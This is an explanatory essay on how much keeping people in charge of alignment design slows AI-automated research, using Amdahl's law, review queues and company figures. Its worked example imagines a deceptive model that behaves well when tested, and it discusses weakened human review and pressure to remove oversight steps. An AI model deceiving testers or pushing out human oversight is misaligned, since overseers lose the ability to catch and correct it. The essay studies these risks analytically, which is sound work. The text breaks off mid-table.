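# The speed cost of keeping people in charge of alignment designs, and the pressure to automate alignment research fully

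## What it means for people to keep the overall design

Alignment research is the part of AI research that tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend. Developers train a modern AI model on large amounts of data and feedback rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so they have to test it to find out what it has learned to do. Some alignment researchers work on the training, for example on how to give feedback that rewards honesty and not just the appearance of it. Others study what the model has learned, using tests, monitoring and tools for reading its internal workings. Nobody has a method that is certain to work, and the companies that build the most capable models openly admit this.

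Those companies want AI to do much of the research, partly because few people can do it and they work at human speed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), points out that building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) safely may take a huge amount of difficult work, and that developers may need that work done quickly because AI also accelerates the research that makes models more capable. The companies also want to use AI to judge what models do. Training relies on people for this, and OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) predicted that people will not be able to do it reliably for systems much smarter than they are.

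The overall design is the plan that sets out which alignment methods a company uses, how they fit together and what counts as evidence that the whole is safe. People can keep control of that plan while delegating to AI many bounded subproblems, meaning pieces of research with a stated goal and limits. This arrangement is human-held design authority. Under full automation, AI also sets the directions, combines the results and approves the designs, and no step has to wait for a person.

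### How automating alignment research became a company goal

In 2022 Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposed a "minimal viable product" for alignment, borrowing the start-up term for the simplest version of a product that already does its job. Leike reasoned that people might not be able to find a complete solution to alignment by themselves. A more modest goal was to build an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning the more capable systems that follow. At the time the field had more promising ideas than people to pursue them, and such a system would let an organisation turn computing power into alignment progress. In this first version of the plan, people would choose among ideas generated by AI. Leike expected that judging an idea would often be easier than coming up with one, so people could pick the best of a hundred proposals, or even of a million.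 Leike acknowledged that a system good at alignment research is probably very close to one that speeds up AI progress in general.

A year later OpenAI made the idea a company programme. It set up a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. It gave the team four years, until July 2027. The goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI agent that could do a human researcher's work and that OpenAI could then run in great numbers.

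Carlsmith's essay defines an "alignment MVP" as AI labour that safely performs every cognitive task of alignment research at or above the level of the best human experts. "Hand-off" happens when people no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring that the research is safe or good. A company could have an alignment MVP without hand-off, since even an AI researcher better than any person might still work under human evaluation. An AI system's ability to choose a research direction is also separate from its authority to do so. A company may withhold that choice from a system that is able to make it, or give it to one that chooses badly.

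By September 2026 the aims had grown. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built its planned automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI does not plan a separate system for alignment, because the automated researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". The plan thus uses one kind of system for both AI research and alignment research, which Leike had listed as a drawback. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, holds that developers can steer progress in capabilities, and that so far they have mostly steered it towards recursive self-improvement (AI systems that design and build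 their own more capable successors) along with automated alignment researchers.

### One design with three methods

Suppose a company fears that its next model will be deceptive, behaving well whenever it detects a test and pursuing something else the rest of the time. People at the company decide to defend against this with three methods from OpenAI's 2023 list. In scalable oversight, AI systems help evaluate work that is too difficult for people to evaluate alone. Automated interpretability is an automated search of a model's internal activity for signs of trouble. In adversarial testing, researchers train misaligned models on purpose and check whether their techniques detect these models.

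At this meeting people have picked three methods from a list and decided that these, and not the others, deserve the company's computing power. They have also decided that deception is the threat to worry about and what would count as success, which might be catching nineteen out of twenty of the deliberately deceptive models.

Then they write a brief that sets a bounded subproblem for each method. The interpretability brief could specify a detector that reads the model's internal activity and flags deceptive answers, with no more than one false alarm per thousand honest answers and within a fixed limit on computing time. AI agents, perhaps hundreds in parallel, write the code, run the experiments, discard the detectors that fail and try new ones, perhaps for days. The agents make many choices along the way, so handing them the brief also hands them some small-scale direction-setting. People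 still choose the problem and the test that a solution has to pass.

When the three results come back, people have to integrate them, which means combining them into the overall design and judging whether the whole design works. This can reveal problems that none of the briefs mentions. For example, the agents may have tuned the detector on the same deceptive models that the adversarial test uses. Both pieces of work would then meet their briefs, but together they would show little about whether the detector can recognise new models. Or the AI assistants that help with oversight may be copies of the model under suspicion and share its blind spots. People approve the defence and decide whether the model may go into use only after integration.

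### Four functions and a scale of automation

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, supply a vocabulary for these steps. They work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and they cover all AI research and development (AI R&D), not only alignment. They separate four functions that a company can delegate:

- Execution is the work itself, such as writing research code or generating training data.
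- Review covers two things: monitoring AI agents for harmful behaviour, and checking the quality of their goals, plans and results.
- Direction-setting means deciding which research questions to investigate and which experiments to run.
- Authorization is the approval of decisions whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if they turned out wrong, for instance a costly training run, the deployment of a model, or weaker oversight of AI agents.

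Their scheme has no separate entry for integration. Review comes closest, but a reviewer can approve three pieces of work one by one without asking whether they work together, as the detector example shows. Integration is therefore worth treating separately.

| Step in the example | Function | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the threat, the three methods and the standard of evidence | Direction-setting | People |
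| Develop each method within its brief | Execution | AI |
| Pick the next experiment within a brief | Direction-setting on a small scale | AI |
| Check code, results and the agents' conduct | Review | AI first, people for selected cases |
| Join the three results and judge the whole | Integration | People |
| Approve the defence and the model's use | Authorization | People |

Delegation also comes in degrees. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, breaks the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings, and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. Pistillo and colleagues call these ratings automation levels, AL0 to AL5.

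| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | Nothing of value | Everything |
| AL1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The work, in the same way as before |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of it and review everything |
| AL3, collaborates | Large chunks, under close direction | Make the calls and stitch the pieces together |
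| AL4, leads | Most of the task from start to finish, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course, approve the output |
| AL5, autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

The step from AL3 to AL4 matters most for the overall design, because at AL3 people still put the parts together. In the example, AI could develop the deception detector at AL4 while the project as a whole sits at AL3 or lower. People can therefore keep authority over the design even when the parts are very highly automated, and a company's average level doesn't measure who holds that authority. Pistillo and colleagues say that an average can also hide a single line of research in which AI leads every task. Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective.

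The same caution applies to the most quoted figure on this scale, Anthropic's report that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI R&D work (and operates fully autonomously in none of the work it measured). In their opening summary, Pistillo and colleagues take the figure to mean that companies increasingly hand decisions about safety assessments and deployment to AI agents. The definition of AL4 does not support that reading, because a person still approves the output at that level. They later write that consequential go/no-go decisions remain under human control.

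### Measurable tasks and hard-to-supervise tasks

How safely people can delegate a task depends largely on whether anyone can tell a good result from a bad one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses Leike's 2024 distinction between "crisp" and "fuzzy" tasks. A crisp task, such as writing a mathematical proof or the code for an experiment, has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer is correct. A fuzzy task, such as working out what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

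The term "fuzzy" covers slightly more tasks than the ones that matter most here. Bowkis and colleagues count object recognition in images as fuzzy, because it is hard to specify what makes an answer right. Yet people are very good at it, and a developer can train and check a model against their answers. From here on, a hard-to-supervise task is one that has no clear success measure and on which human judgement is also unreliable. A measurable task is one with a clear test of success.

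Alignment research contains a lot of work that is hard to supervise. One reason, according to Bowkis and colleagues, is that researchers cannot observe in advance whether a model will take a misaligned action once it is in use. They have to rely on indirect evidence: behavioural tests, signals from inside the model, the results of deliberate attacks, or trials on weaker and safer models. Each of these may produce a precise number, but researchers still have to judge what the numbers together imply about the real model.

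Carlsmith sorts research similarly, but into three grades. The first is work judged only by whether a metric improved, which includes much of capabilities research. The second is "normal science", which uses experiments, predictions and mathematics. Carlsmith places a large part of alignment research in this grade and is fairly optimistic about evaluating it. The third is conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking about it. Carlsmith compares it to philosophy and futurism, fields with a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

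In the three-method example, people can measure the detector's false-alarm rate, but it is hard for them to check whether the detector, the oversight assistants and the adversarial tests together defend against deception. So when people keep authority over the design, they mostly keep the steps on which their own judgement is weakest. That seems to be a fair argument for handing those steps to AI, but it also seems right that a bad answer from an AI system would be hardest to notice there.

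### Who decides now

As of late 2026, the companies have delegated the four functions very unevenly. Pistillo and colleagues conclude from public sources that execution is almost fully delegated, that AI agents do most of the review while people see only a tiny fraction of agent activity, and that decision-making has been delegated least. Chief executives, chief scientists, the officers responsible for a company's safety policy, and safety committees make the go/no-go decisions. OpenAI similarly said in September 2026 that its people still choose the research priorities, pick which ideas and results to follow up, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. These are the companies' own descriptions, and they don't show how much independent thought goes into an approval.

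They also leave open whether the research has to stop while a person decides. Carlsmith notes that people could evaluate automated research as it comes out and step in only when they see a problem, which would contribute to safety without directly delaying the research. Under the kind of authorization OpenAI describes, however, a training run that needs approval does not start until someone gives it.

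The central dispute is how to interpret that wait, since the human part of the design may be a bottleneck, a safeguard, or both. Pistillo and colleagues describe the steps people still control as bottlenecks that competition will push companies to remove, and they consider removing them a serious danger.

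## How much a human step slows a research process run mostly by AI

How much waiting for people slows research depends on how long everything else takes. Suppose researchers without AI help need 100 days to take one piece of alignment research from a question to an approved result. They spend 90 of those days writing code, running experiments and analysing data. They spend the other 10 choosing the question, combining the results and deciding whether to approve them, and no other work can proceed until they finish. These numbers, and those in later variations on the 100-day cycle, are illustrative, not measured.

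If AI takes over the 90 days of work and does it ten times faster, that work takes 9 days. The 10 human days don't change, so the cycle takes 19 days and runs about 5.3 times faster than before. If AI does the same work a hundred times faster, it needs only 0.9 days, but the cycle still takes 10.9 days, which is about 9.2 times faster than at the start. The second tenfold increase in AI speed therefore makes the whole cycle less than twice as fast.

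### Amdahl's law and the price of the human step

The human share, h, is the fraction of the original cycle that people still do while everything else waits, here 0.1. The AI speed factor, k, is how many times faster the automated part runs than it did when people did it. If the original cycle has length 1, the human part still takes h and the automated part takes (1 − h)/k. The speed-up S is the old length divided by the new one:

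S = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

However large k becomes, S stays below 1/h, which is 10 in the example.

Engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. His original paper (Amdahl, 1967), which has no equations, estimates how much faster a computer with many processors could be than a computer with one. About 40 percent of the instructions computers executed were data-management "housekeeping", which apparently had to run in sequence. Amdahl thought designers might halve this share but were unlikely to cut it by two thirds, and concluded that the overhead alone would limit the speedup to between five and seven times. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies the argument to people who work with AI agents. The agents take the place of the extra processors, and the serial part consists of decisions that a person has to make because an agent cannot infer them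 from the information it has. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* applies the law to the company itself, where human code review has become a new bottleneck.

S compares the new cycle with the old one. A company that is thinking about removing the human step needs a different comparison, with a cycle in which AI does everything k times faster. The price of the human step is how many times faster that fully automated cycle would run:

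k/S = k × (h + (1 − h)/k) = 1 + h(k − 1)

For the example, with h = 0.1, this gives:

| AI speed factor k | Cycle with the human step | Cycle without it | Speed-up S | Price of the human step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 days | 10 days | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 10.9 days | 1 day | 9.2 | 10.9 |
| 1,000 | 10.1 days | 0.1 days | 9.9 | 100.9 |

People do the same ten days of work in every row, but the slowdown factor rises with k because more automated research would fit into those ten days. The human step adds almost the same time to each cycle throughout, 9 days at k = 10 and 9.9 days at k = 100. Ten days is a long delay if a competitor completes a cycle every day, even though it seems a short time to wait before deploying a model. To hold the slowdown to a factor of 2, people could do only about 11 of the original hundred days of work at k = 10, and about one day at k = 100.

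This measure of the slowdown covers only speed. It assumes that AI would do the human part as well as people do, which only experiments can show.

An early version of the worry appeared in an online forum discussion about AI tools that people steer. One participant argued that agents working without people will outcompete these tools, because the human is the serial component that the rest of the process has to wait for. They said they would be very surprised if human-steered tools sped up research by even 50 percent. Another participant replied that nobody had settled how far human-steered AI can go, and that this was a reason to build better tools for keeping people involved.

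The formula shows how pessimistic the 50 percent guess was. The gain would stay below 50 percent at any AI speed only if people did at least two thirds of the original cycle themselves. That is hard to reconcile with companies where AI agents now carry out nearly all of the execution. The claim that agents will win the race is stronger, since the slowdown from keeping people involved does grow with k, but it depends on how well the formula's assumptions hold.

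### When people get faster or work in parallel

AI can also speed up the human part. Suppose AI summaries and checks let people choose, join and approve three times faster and equally well. Their ten days become 3.3, the cycle at k = 100 takes 4.2 days, and S rises from 9.2 to about 24. The slowdown from keeping people involved falls from a factor of 10.9 to 4.2. Speeding up the automated part further could not achieve as much, since even infinitely fast AI would only bring S to 10 if the human part still took ten days. But this is a one-off gain. It raises the ceiling on S from 10 to 30, and the slowdown still grows with k.

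Liang gives a reason to doubt that better tools will eliminate the human part. In Liang's model, people specify a task, break it into pieces, check the output and correct errors, and the effort for each grows in proportion to the size of the task. Liang simulated tasks in which 30 percent of the decisions were new to the agent. A more capable agent that corrected many of its own errors cut human effort per decision from 0.84 to 0.36 units, but a task twice as large still took twice the effort. The simulations are not independent evidence of this proportionality, because the model assumes it, as Liang acknowledges. Liang also lists conditions under which it would not hold. Automatic tests or formal proofs could make checking almost effortless, and an agent that learned during a task would need less and less instruction. Automatic checking would do little for the overall design, though, because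 there is no clear measure of success to check it against.

The formula also assumes that the agents are idle whenever people are working. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, uses the same arithmetic but notes that real workflows are not serial. Their length depends on the critical path (the longest chain of steps that must wait for one another), competition for shared resources and when people are available. If people think while experiments run, part of their time is no longer on the critical path, and the serial share shrinks.

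The time saved by overlapping human and automated work depends on k, because within one cycle the overlap can last only as long as the automated work does. At k = 10, the automated work takes 9 days, so perfect overlap would cut the cycle from 19 days to 10. At k = 100, it takes 0.9 days, so perfect overlap would cut the cycle only from 10.9 days to 10.

To speed up the process further, the agents have to start the next piece of work before people have finished judging the last one. Carlsmith's idea that people step in only when they see a problem works roughly this way. If only 2 of the 10 days of human work then hold up the process, the cycle takes 2.9 days and the slowdown falls to a factor of 2.9. But each cycle still requires ten days of human work, so if one person used to do it, the company now needs three or four to keep up. A mistake can also spread through the next two or three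 cycles before anyone catches it.

### When more AI work makes up for less human judgement

In Amdahl's formula, research always needs the same amount of human judgement for a given amount of other work. A company with very fast AI would probably change that ratio. If it used to test only the idea its most experienced researcher preferred, it could now test fifty and choose between them based on the results.

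Economists measure how easily more of one input makes up for less of another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0 it cannot make up for it at all. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives the most research that a fixed staff could produce with unlimited AI labour if only people can do a share h of the tasks. As a multiple of what the staff would produce alone, this ceiling is

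1 / h^(1/(1 − σ))

At σ = 0 the expression reduces to Amdahl's 1/h, so for h = 0.1 the ceiling is 10. At Tadepalli's baseline of σ = 0.61, it is about 370. These ceilings assume unlimited AI labour, which is unrealistic, but even with AI labour worth a hundred times the human staff, the same model gives about 68 times the research, compared with 10 under the fixed recipe. The result therefore depends heavily on σ. Tadepalli takes the baseline value from a general economic model of AI automation, not from observing researchers, and considers anything from 0 to 0.83 possible.

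Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested the strict version with a figure from Anthropic. The company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the years up to 2024. Kwa assumes that they used to spend half their time coding. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, then even if coding took no time, people could only double the time they spent on other work, so the output of both would only double. An eightfold increase in code would be impossible with fixed proportions, and Kwa concludes that σ is probably at least 0.5.

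The test works only if the extra code advances the research, and people who can get code with almost no effort may produce a lot that doesn't. Kwa lists this as one way the estimate could be wrong, along with wordier code and the fun of coding with AI, and notes that others at METR disagree with the analysis.

Substitution also seems likely to work better for some human steps than for others. If agents can run fifty experiments cheaply, it matters less which one a person would have picked, so running more experiments can partly replace direction-setting. More tests can also supply more evidence for integration, but somebody still has to judge what the evidence shows overall. Authorization has no substitute, because extra experiments can't satisfy a rule that a person must approve a training run. Amdahl's law therefore applies most strictly to approvals, which may take up only a small part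 of the ten days.

### When research also waits for computing power

The calculation so far assumes that all work left to AI runs k times faster. Large experiments and training runs do not, because their length depends on the available chips. Suppose that 20 of the original 100 days are spent waiting for computing that nobody can speed up, 10 are human work, and AI accelerates the other 70. At k = 100, the cycle takes 20 + 10 + 0.7 = 30.7 days. If AI also takes over the human step, the cycle takes 20 + 0.8 = 20.8 days. Removing people therefore makes the cycle about 1.5 times faster, compared with 10.9 times if the computing could be accelerated too.

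If c is the share of the original cycle that waits for computing, the human step can slow the process by a factor of at most 1 + h/c, however fast AI becomes. The slowdown therefore levels off instead of rising steadily as it does in the table. The limit can still be high. With h at 0.1, it is 11 if computing takes up only 1 percent of the original cycle.

The research organisation Forethought interviewed five researchers from leading AI companies for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). It asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee and that each copy thought 30 times faster than a person, giving a company 900 times as much thinking to spend on research. Forethought's main takeaway from the interviews was that computing power for experiments would probably still be a bottleneck.

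The limit could be looser than in the 100-day example, where waiting for computing alone keeps the speed-up below 5 times. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a standard economic formula in which extra thinking can make up for some of the missing experiments. With one setting of that formula, unlimited AI labour with fixed computing power would speed up software progress by at most about 30 times.

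Choosing experiments well also matters more when computing is scarce. In the forum debate *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, one contributor grants that excellent choices can partly compensate for slow execution, although a process can still get stuck at its slowest step. Suppose that the AI in the example chose directions somewhat less well than people and therefore needed 50% more computing. The fully automated cycle would then take 30.8 days, and the company would gain nothing by removing the human step.

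Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that a research effort can absorb only as much work as its tools can divide, coordinate and integrate. If hundreds of agents produce results faster than anyone can integrate them, a company that removes the human integrator will still need another way to do that work.

### When many results need the same reviewers

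A review can be short and still hold up research for a long time, if many results need one at once. Take a team that can complete 50 reviews in a 40-hour week, one after another, so that a review takes 48 minutes on average. In the simplest model of random arrivals, requests come in at random moments and review times vary at random around their average. The mean time from a request to a finished review, in weeks, is then

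1 / (reviews the team can do per week − requests per week)

At 45 requests a week this is 0.2 weeks, or one working day, and at 49 it is a week. Above 50 there is no stable average, because the backlog grows for as long as the overload lasts. These numbers are also only an illustration.

Four more requests a week make the wait five times longer because of the randomness. Reviewers are idle in quiet hours and cannot use that time later. When requests bunch up, a team that is almost fully booked has little spare time to catch up.

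In Amdahl's formula, h stays the same whatever the agents do, whereas in a queue, the wait grows with the agents' output. A team that can do 50 reviews a week and gets 25 requests is busy only half the time, but its backlog will keep growing if the agents more than double their requests. Near that limit, a small increase in capacity helps a lot. If the team got 49 requests a week, raising its capacity from 50 reviews to 55 would cut the mean turnaround time from a week to less than a working day. Only measurements inside the companies can show how close real review teams are to their limit.

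Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, call the two sides of such a queue oversight demand and oversight capacity. Automated research raises demand by producing more experiments, code and decisions per week, and faster progress can also raise the stakes of each decision. Capacity can rise if automation gives researchers more time to review or better tools for it. It can also fall if companies employ fewer researchers or if those who remain lose their hands-on knowledge of the systems. Chan and colleagues add that a company may have the capacity for oversight and not use it. An overloaded team can easily do this by looking less closely at each request. That shortens the queue, so someone who looked only at waiting times would think the problem had gone away.

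### From faster researchers to faster AI progress

Doubling the speed of researchers does not double the speed of AI progress. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, estimates how much AI progress speeds up when researchers work faster. It responds to Anthropic's report of a fourfold productivity gain from its model Claude Mythos Preview. It measures such gains as "serial labor acceleration", which is how many times faster all employees would have to work, at everything they do, for the company to be just as well off without AI.

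Redwood's rough formula for the speed of AI R&D is

(speed of labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

If both inputs double, research goes twice as fast, but if only labour speeds up, the gain is smaller. Making labour four times faster makes research about 2.15 times faster. Redwood assumes that about two thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and one third from larger training runs, which faster researchers do not accelerate. AI progress therefore speeds up by a factor of 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75. To double the pace of AI progress, labour would have to be about 5.3 times faster.

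The exponents are a judgement call, and Redwood also finds 0.7 or 0.3 for labour somewhat plausible. A doubling takes labour that is 3.7 times faster with an exponent of 0.7, and 21 times faster with 0.3. Redwood believes the forecasting model of another group, the AI Futures Project, would require labour about 8 times faster. Anthropic put the requirement at roughly ten times the productivity gain it observed, which would be about 40 times if it meant the fourfold figure literally, and Redwood is very sceptical of that.

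The 100-day cycle at k = 10 also happens to run 5.3 times faster. If that counts as labour speed, AI progress doubles. Without the human step, labour would be 10 times faster and AI progress about 2.7 times faster. The human step therefore slows labour by a factor of 1.9 but AI progress by only about 1.35. Redwood trusts the formula only for increases of less than about 30 times, so it is of little use for k = 100.

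Some evidence suggests that acceleration has not yet reached a limit. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks examining the company's data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimates Anthropic now improves its models at roughly twice its previous pace, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is compatible with Amdahl's law, under which the human step takes up little of the cycle at first and most of it later, as the other steps speed up. Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which probably need the least human judgement.

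Redwood's conversion is for AI progress as a whole and may not apply to alignment research. Larger training runs do not by themselves make a model safer, so it seems right to leave out the third of progress that comes from them, which reduces the slowdown in the example to a factor of about 1.4. Work on the overall design is partly conceptual and needs fewer experiments, so its slowdown is probably closer to the full 1.9. If so, keeping people involved slows research least where it already has to wait for computing, and most in conceptual work, which is also the hardest to check.

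## What AI companies have measured about waiting for people

Companies rarely measure the human share h or the AI speed factor k used in the speed formula. They count the hours agents run, the tasks agents finish and the code that people merge. Anthropic has also looked at how long its agents sit idle. All of these figures need some interpretation before they can help estimate h or k, and companies report most of them about themselves.

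### How long agents run and how often they need help

OpenAI adds up the running time of its research agents, converts the total into eight-hour workdays and compares it with the workdays of its human staff. In mid-August 2026, it counted 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* gives this as 24.8 hours of agent time per eight-hour human day, summed over agents that run at the same time, including subagents that other agents start. Three agents that run side by side all day therefore count as three workdays even if two of them spend the day on a dead end, so the ratio is not an estimate of k.

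By October the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), and more than two thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once. An average per researcher may not be quite the same measure as a total per human workday, but use is clearly rising. It is also very uneven. In August the median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices, while the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. By October the median was $2,400. The heaviest use was up to $23,000, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

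Success rates come closer to measuring useful work. OpenAI estimates that on delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, its agents succeeded without help 23 percent of the time in March and 46 percent in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Researchers also changed what they delegated over those months, as The Rundown AI notes, so part of the rise may come from better choices about what to delegate. Anthropic reports a 76 percent success rate in May on its most open-ended coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. Both companies have used AI to judge the outcomes. Their rates aren't comparable, because Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are and OpenAI sorts them by how long they would take a person.

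In the six months before OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. If all of those interventions were necessary, agents working alone would have finished fewer than half as many. However, OpenAI's count treats a one-line answer the same as an afternoon of debugging, and these add very different amounts to h.

The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. In October the agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at about 75 percent of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs finished models. A research project that needs both will often still have to wait for a person. OpenAI expects such bottlenecks to matter more as automation advances.

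### What people still spend their time on

OpenAI has sorted its agents' output by kind of work, using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. Every category grew between January and August, including code for research and infrastructure, which was already the largest in January. Technical help and the monitoring of runs also increased notably. High-level planning remained a very small share of the output. Measuring output in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model writes, probably understates what agents contribute to planning, since a good plan can be much shorter than the code needed to carry it out.

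Interviews with OpenAI researchers give weaker support to the same conclusion. The researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed from the work on the model GPT-6 Astra. But they said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had no confidence that people would remain better than agents at coming up with ideas.

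The same division appears outside the AI companies. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding tool, Claude Code. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction, so expertise may reduce how often an agent has to stop and ask.

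Agents have also reduced the time researchers spend waiting for colleagues. Several OpenAI teams held office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers can now ask an agent for help instead, which shortens the cycle without taking any research decisions away from people.

At Anthropic, some of the time that people save seems to go into managing the agents and one another. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that the median employee spends 20 percent more time in meetings than a year earlier. Employees also do more "meta-work", which means monitoring chains of agents and building tools that show what their agents are doing. This work hardly existed in the original cycle, and the formula leaves it out because h covers only the work people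 did before and still do.

### What an idle agent is waiting for

The figures on meetings and meta-work come from *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the most direct study of waiting so far. The researchers used the company's personnel records, agent logs, calendars and internal messages, and interviewed 17 employees. By August, interactive agents, which employees start and steer, were running six hours for every hour an employee worked. The researchers conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck for what agents produce.

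The best-known number from AI companies is 80 percent, but accounts differ on what it measures. Fortin (2026), in *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*, and Dominguez (2026), in *The Agent Workforce Kit*, describe it as the share of an interactive session's time the agent spends waiting for a person to answer. Quiroz-Gutierrez instead describes it as the share of session delays that result from waiting for human input, in which case it wouldn't show how long the delays are. The first reading fits better with the summary by the software engineer Lorin Hochstein (2026), who writes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the agents spend more time waiting for people than working.

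On that reading, the figure gives a rough limit on what waiting costs within one session. Let w be the share of today's cycle that passes while the agent waits for a person. If AI did the human part too, k times faster, the session would run faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − w) + w/k)

With w at 0.8, the human step slows the work by a factor of about 3.6 at k = 10 and 4.8 at k = 100. The factor can't exceed 5, because the agent's own work takes a fifth of the time. That limit applies only to today's agents. If agents got faster while people didn't, w would rise towards 1 and the limit would rise too.

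Even 3.6 is probably too high for the research as a whole. An agent may be waiting because its person is thinking hard about the answer, but also because that person is in a meeting or busy with another agent. If an engineer keeps five sessions open and each works for 12 minutes of every hour, every session is idle 80 percent of the time, yet an average of one agent is working at any time. The engineer could lower the idle share by opening fewer sessions, without getting any more done.

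Hochstein points out that the study never addresses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Usually it may not matter much, since a waiting agent costs far less than a waiting employee. It matters when an agent's question holds up all the work that follows, and the 80 percent figure does not separate these questions from the rest. Employees also have trouble telling them apart, and one engineer compared the work to babysitting a child who sounds equally alarmed about an unopened juice box and a cut finger.

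The study also estimates that even non-technical employees would need about half of their working week to read everything their agents write. The estimate is based on the average length of the agents' output, and people don't read all of it. Somebody therefore has to choose what to skip, and how well they choose affects safety more than the reading time does.

### Eight times as much code

The eightfold rise in merged code per Anthropic engineer, which Kwa used to test the formula, is the largest of the companies' headline figures. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged. The eightfold figure is also one of the least informative about progress. Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

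Some of the extra output is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. They were presumably useful, but the company would never have spent four years on them, so they didn't bring its next model forward by four years.

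Employees' own estimates are lower than the code count. In a March poll of 130 people from Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat smaller. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a similar staff survey about model use was weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

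In OpenAI's survey, which asked a different question, the median of 101 respondents would hypothetically give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If that is their break-even point, a team of six with agents is worth as much as a team of ten without them, and agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That is less than half the gain in Anthropic's poll. The companies, months and models differ, but the wording of the questions could explain so much of the gap that neither answer should carry much weight.

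More code also means more to review, which has led to the bottleneck in human code review that Anthropic describes. The company has already added an automated reviewer, which reads proposed changes before they merge. In a test on past changes, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's public site. All of these bugs had got past the people who wrote and checked the code, so the result is good evidence that automated review adds something. But the reviewer would still have missed the other two thirds, so the result isn't evidence that it can replace people.

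### How reviewers cope with twice the load

The best data on what happens to human review come from outside the AI companies. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) made by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer ordered a doubling of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

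The company roughly met the target after ten months. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared the change in developers' output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46, well below the raw doubling. The exact size of the effect remains uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

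Total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, because more people were also contributing code. The number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Most of the extra changes were merged, so there was no growing backlog of the kind the earlier queue model would predict for a team already near its limit. Instead, reviewers looked less closely, and the company moved much of the checking to AI.

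| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
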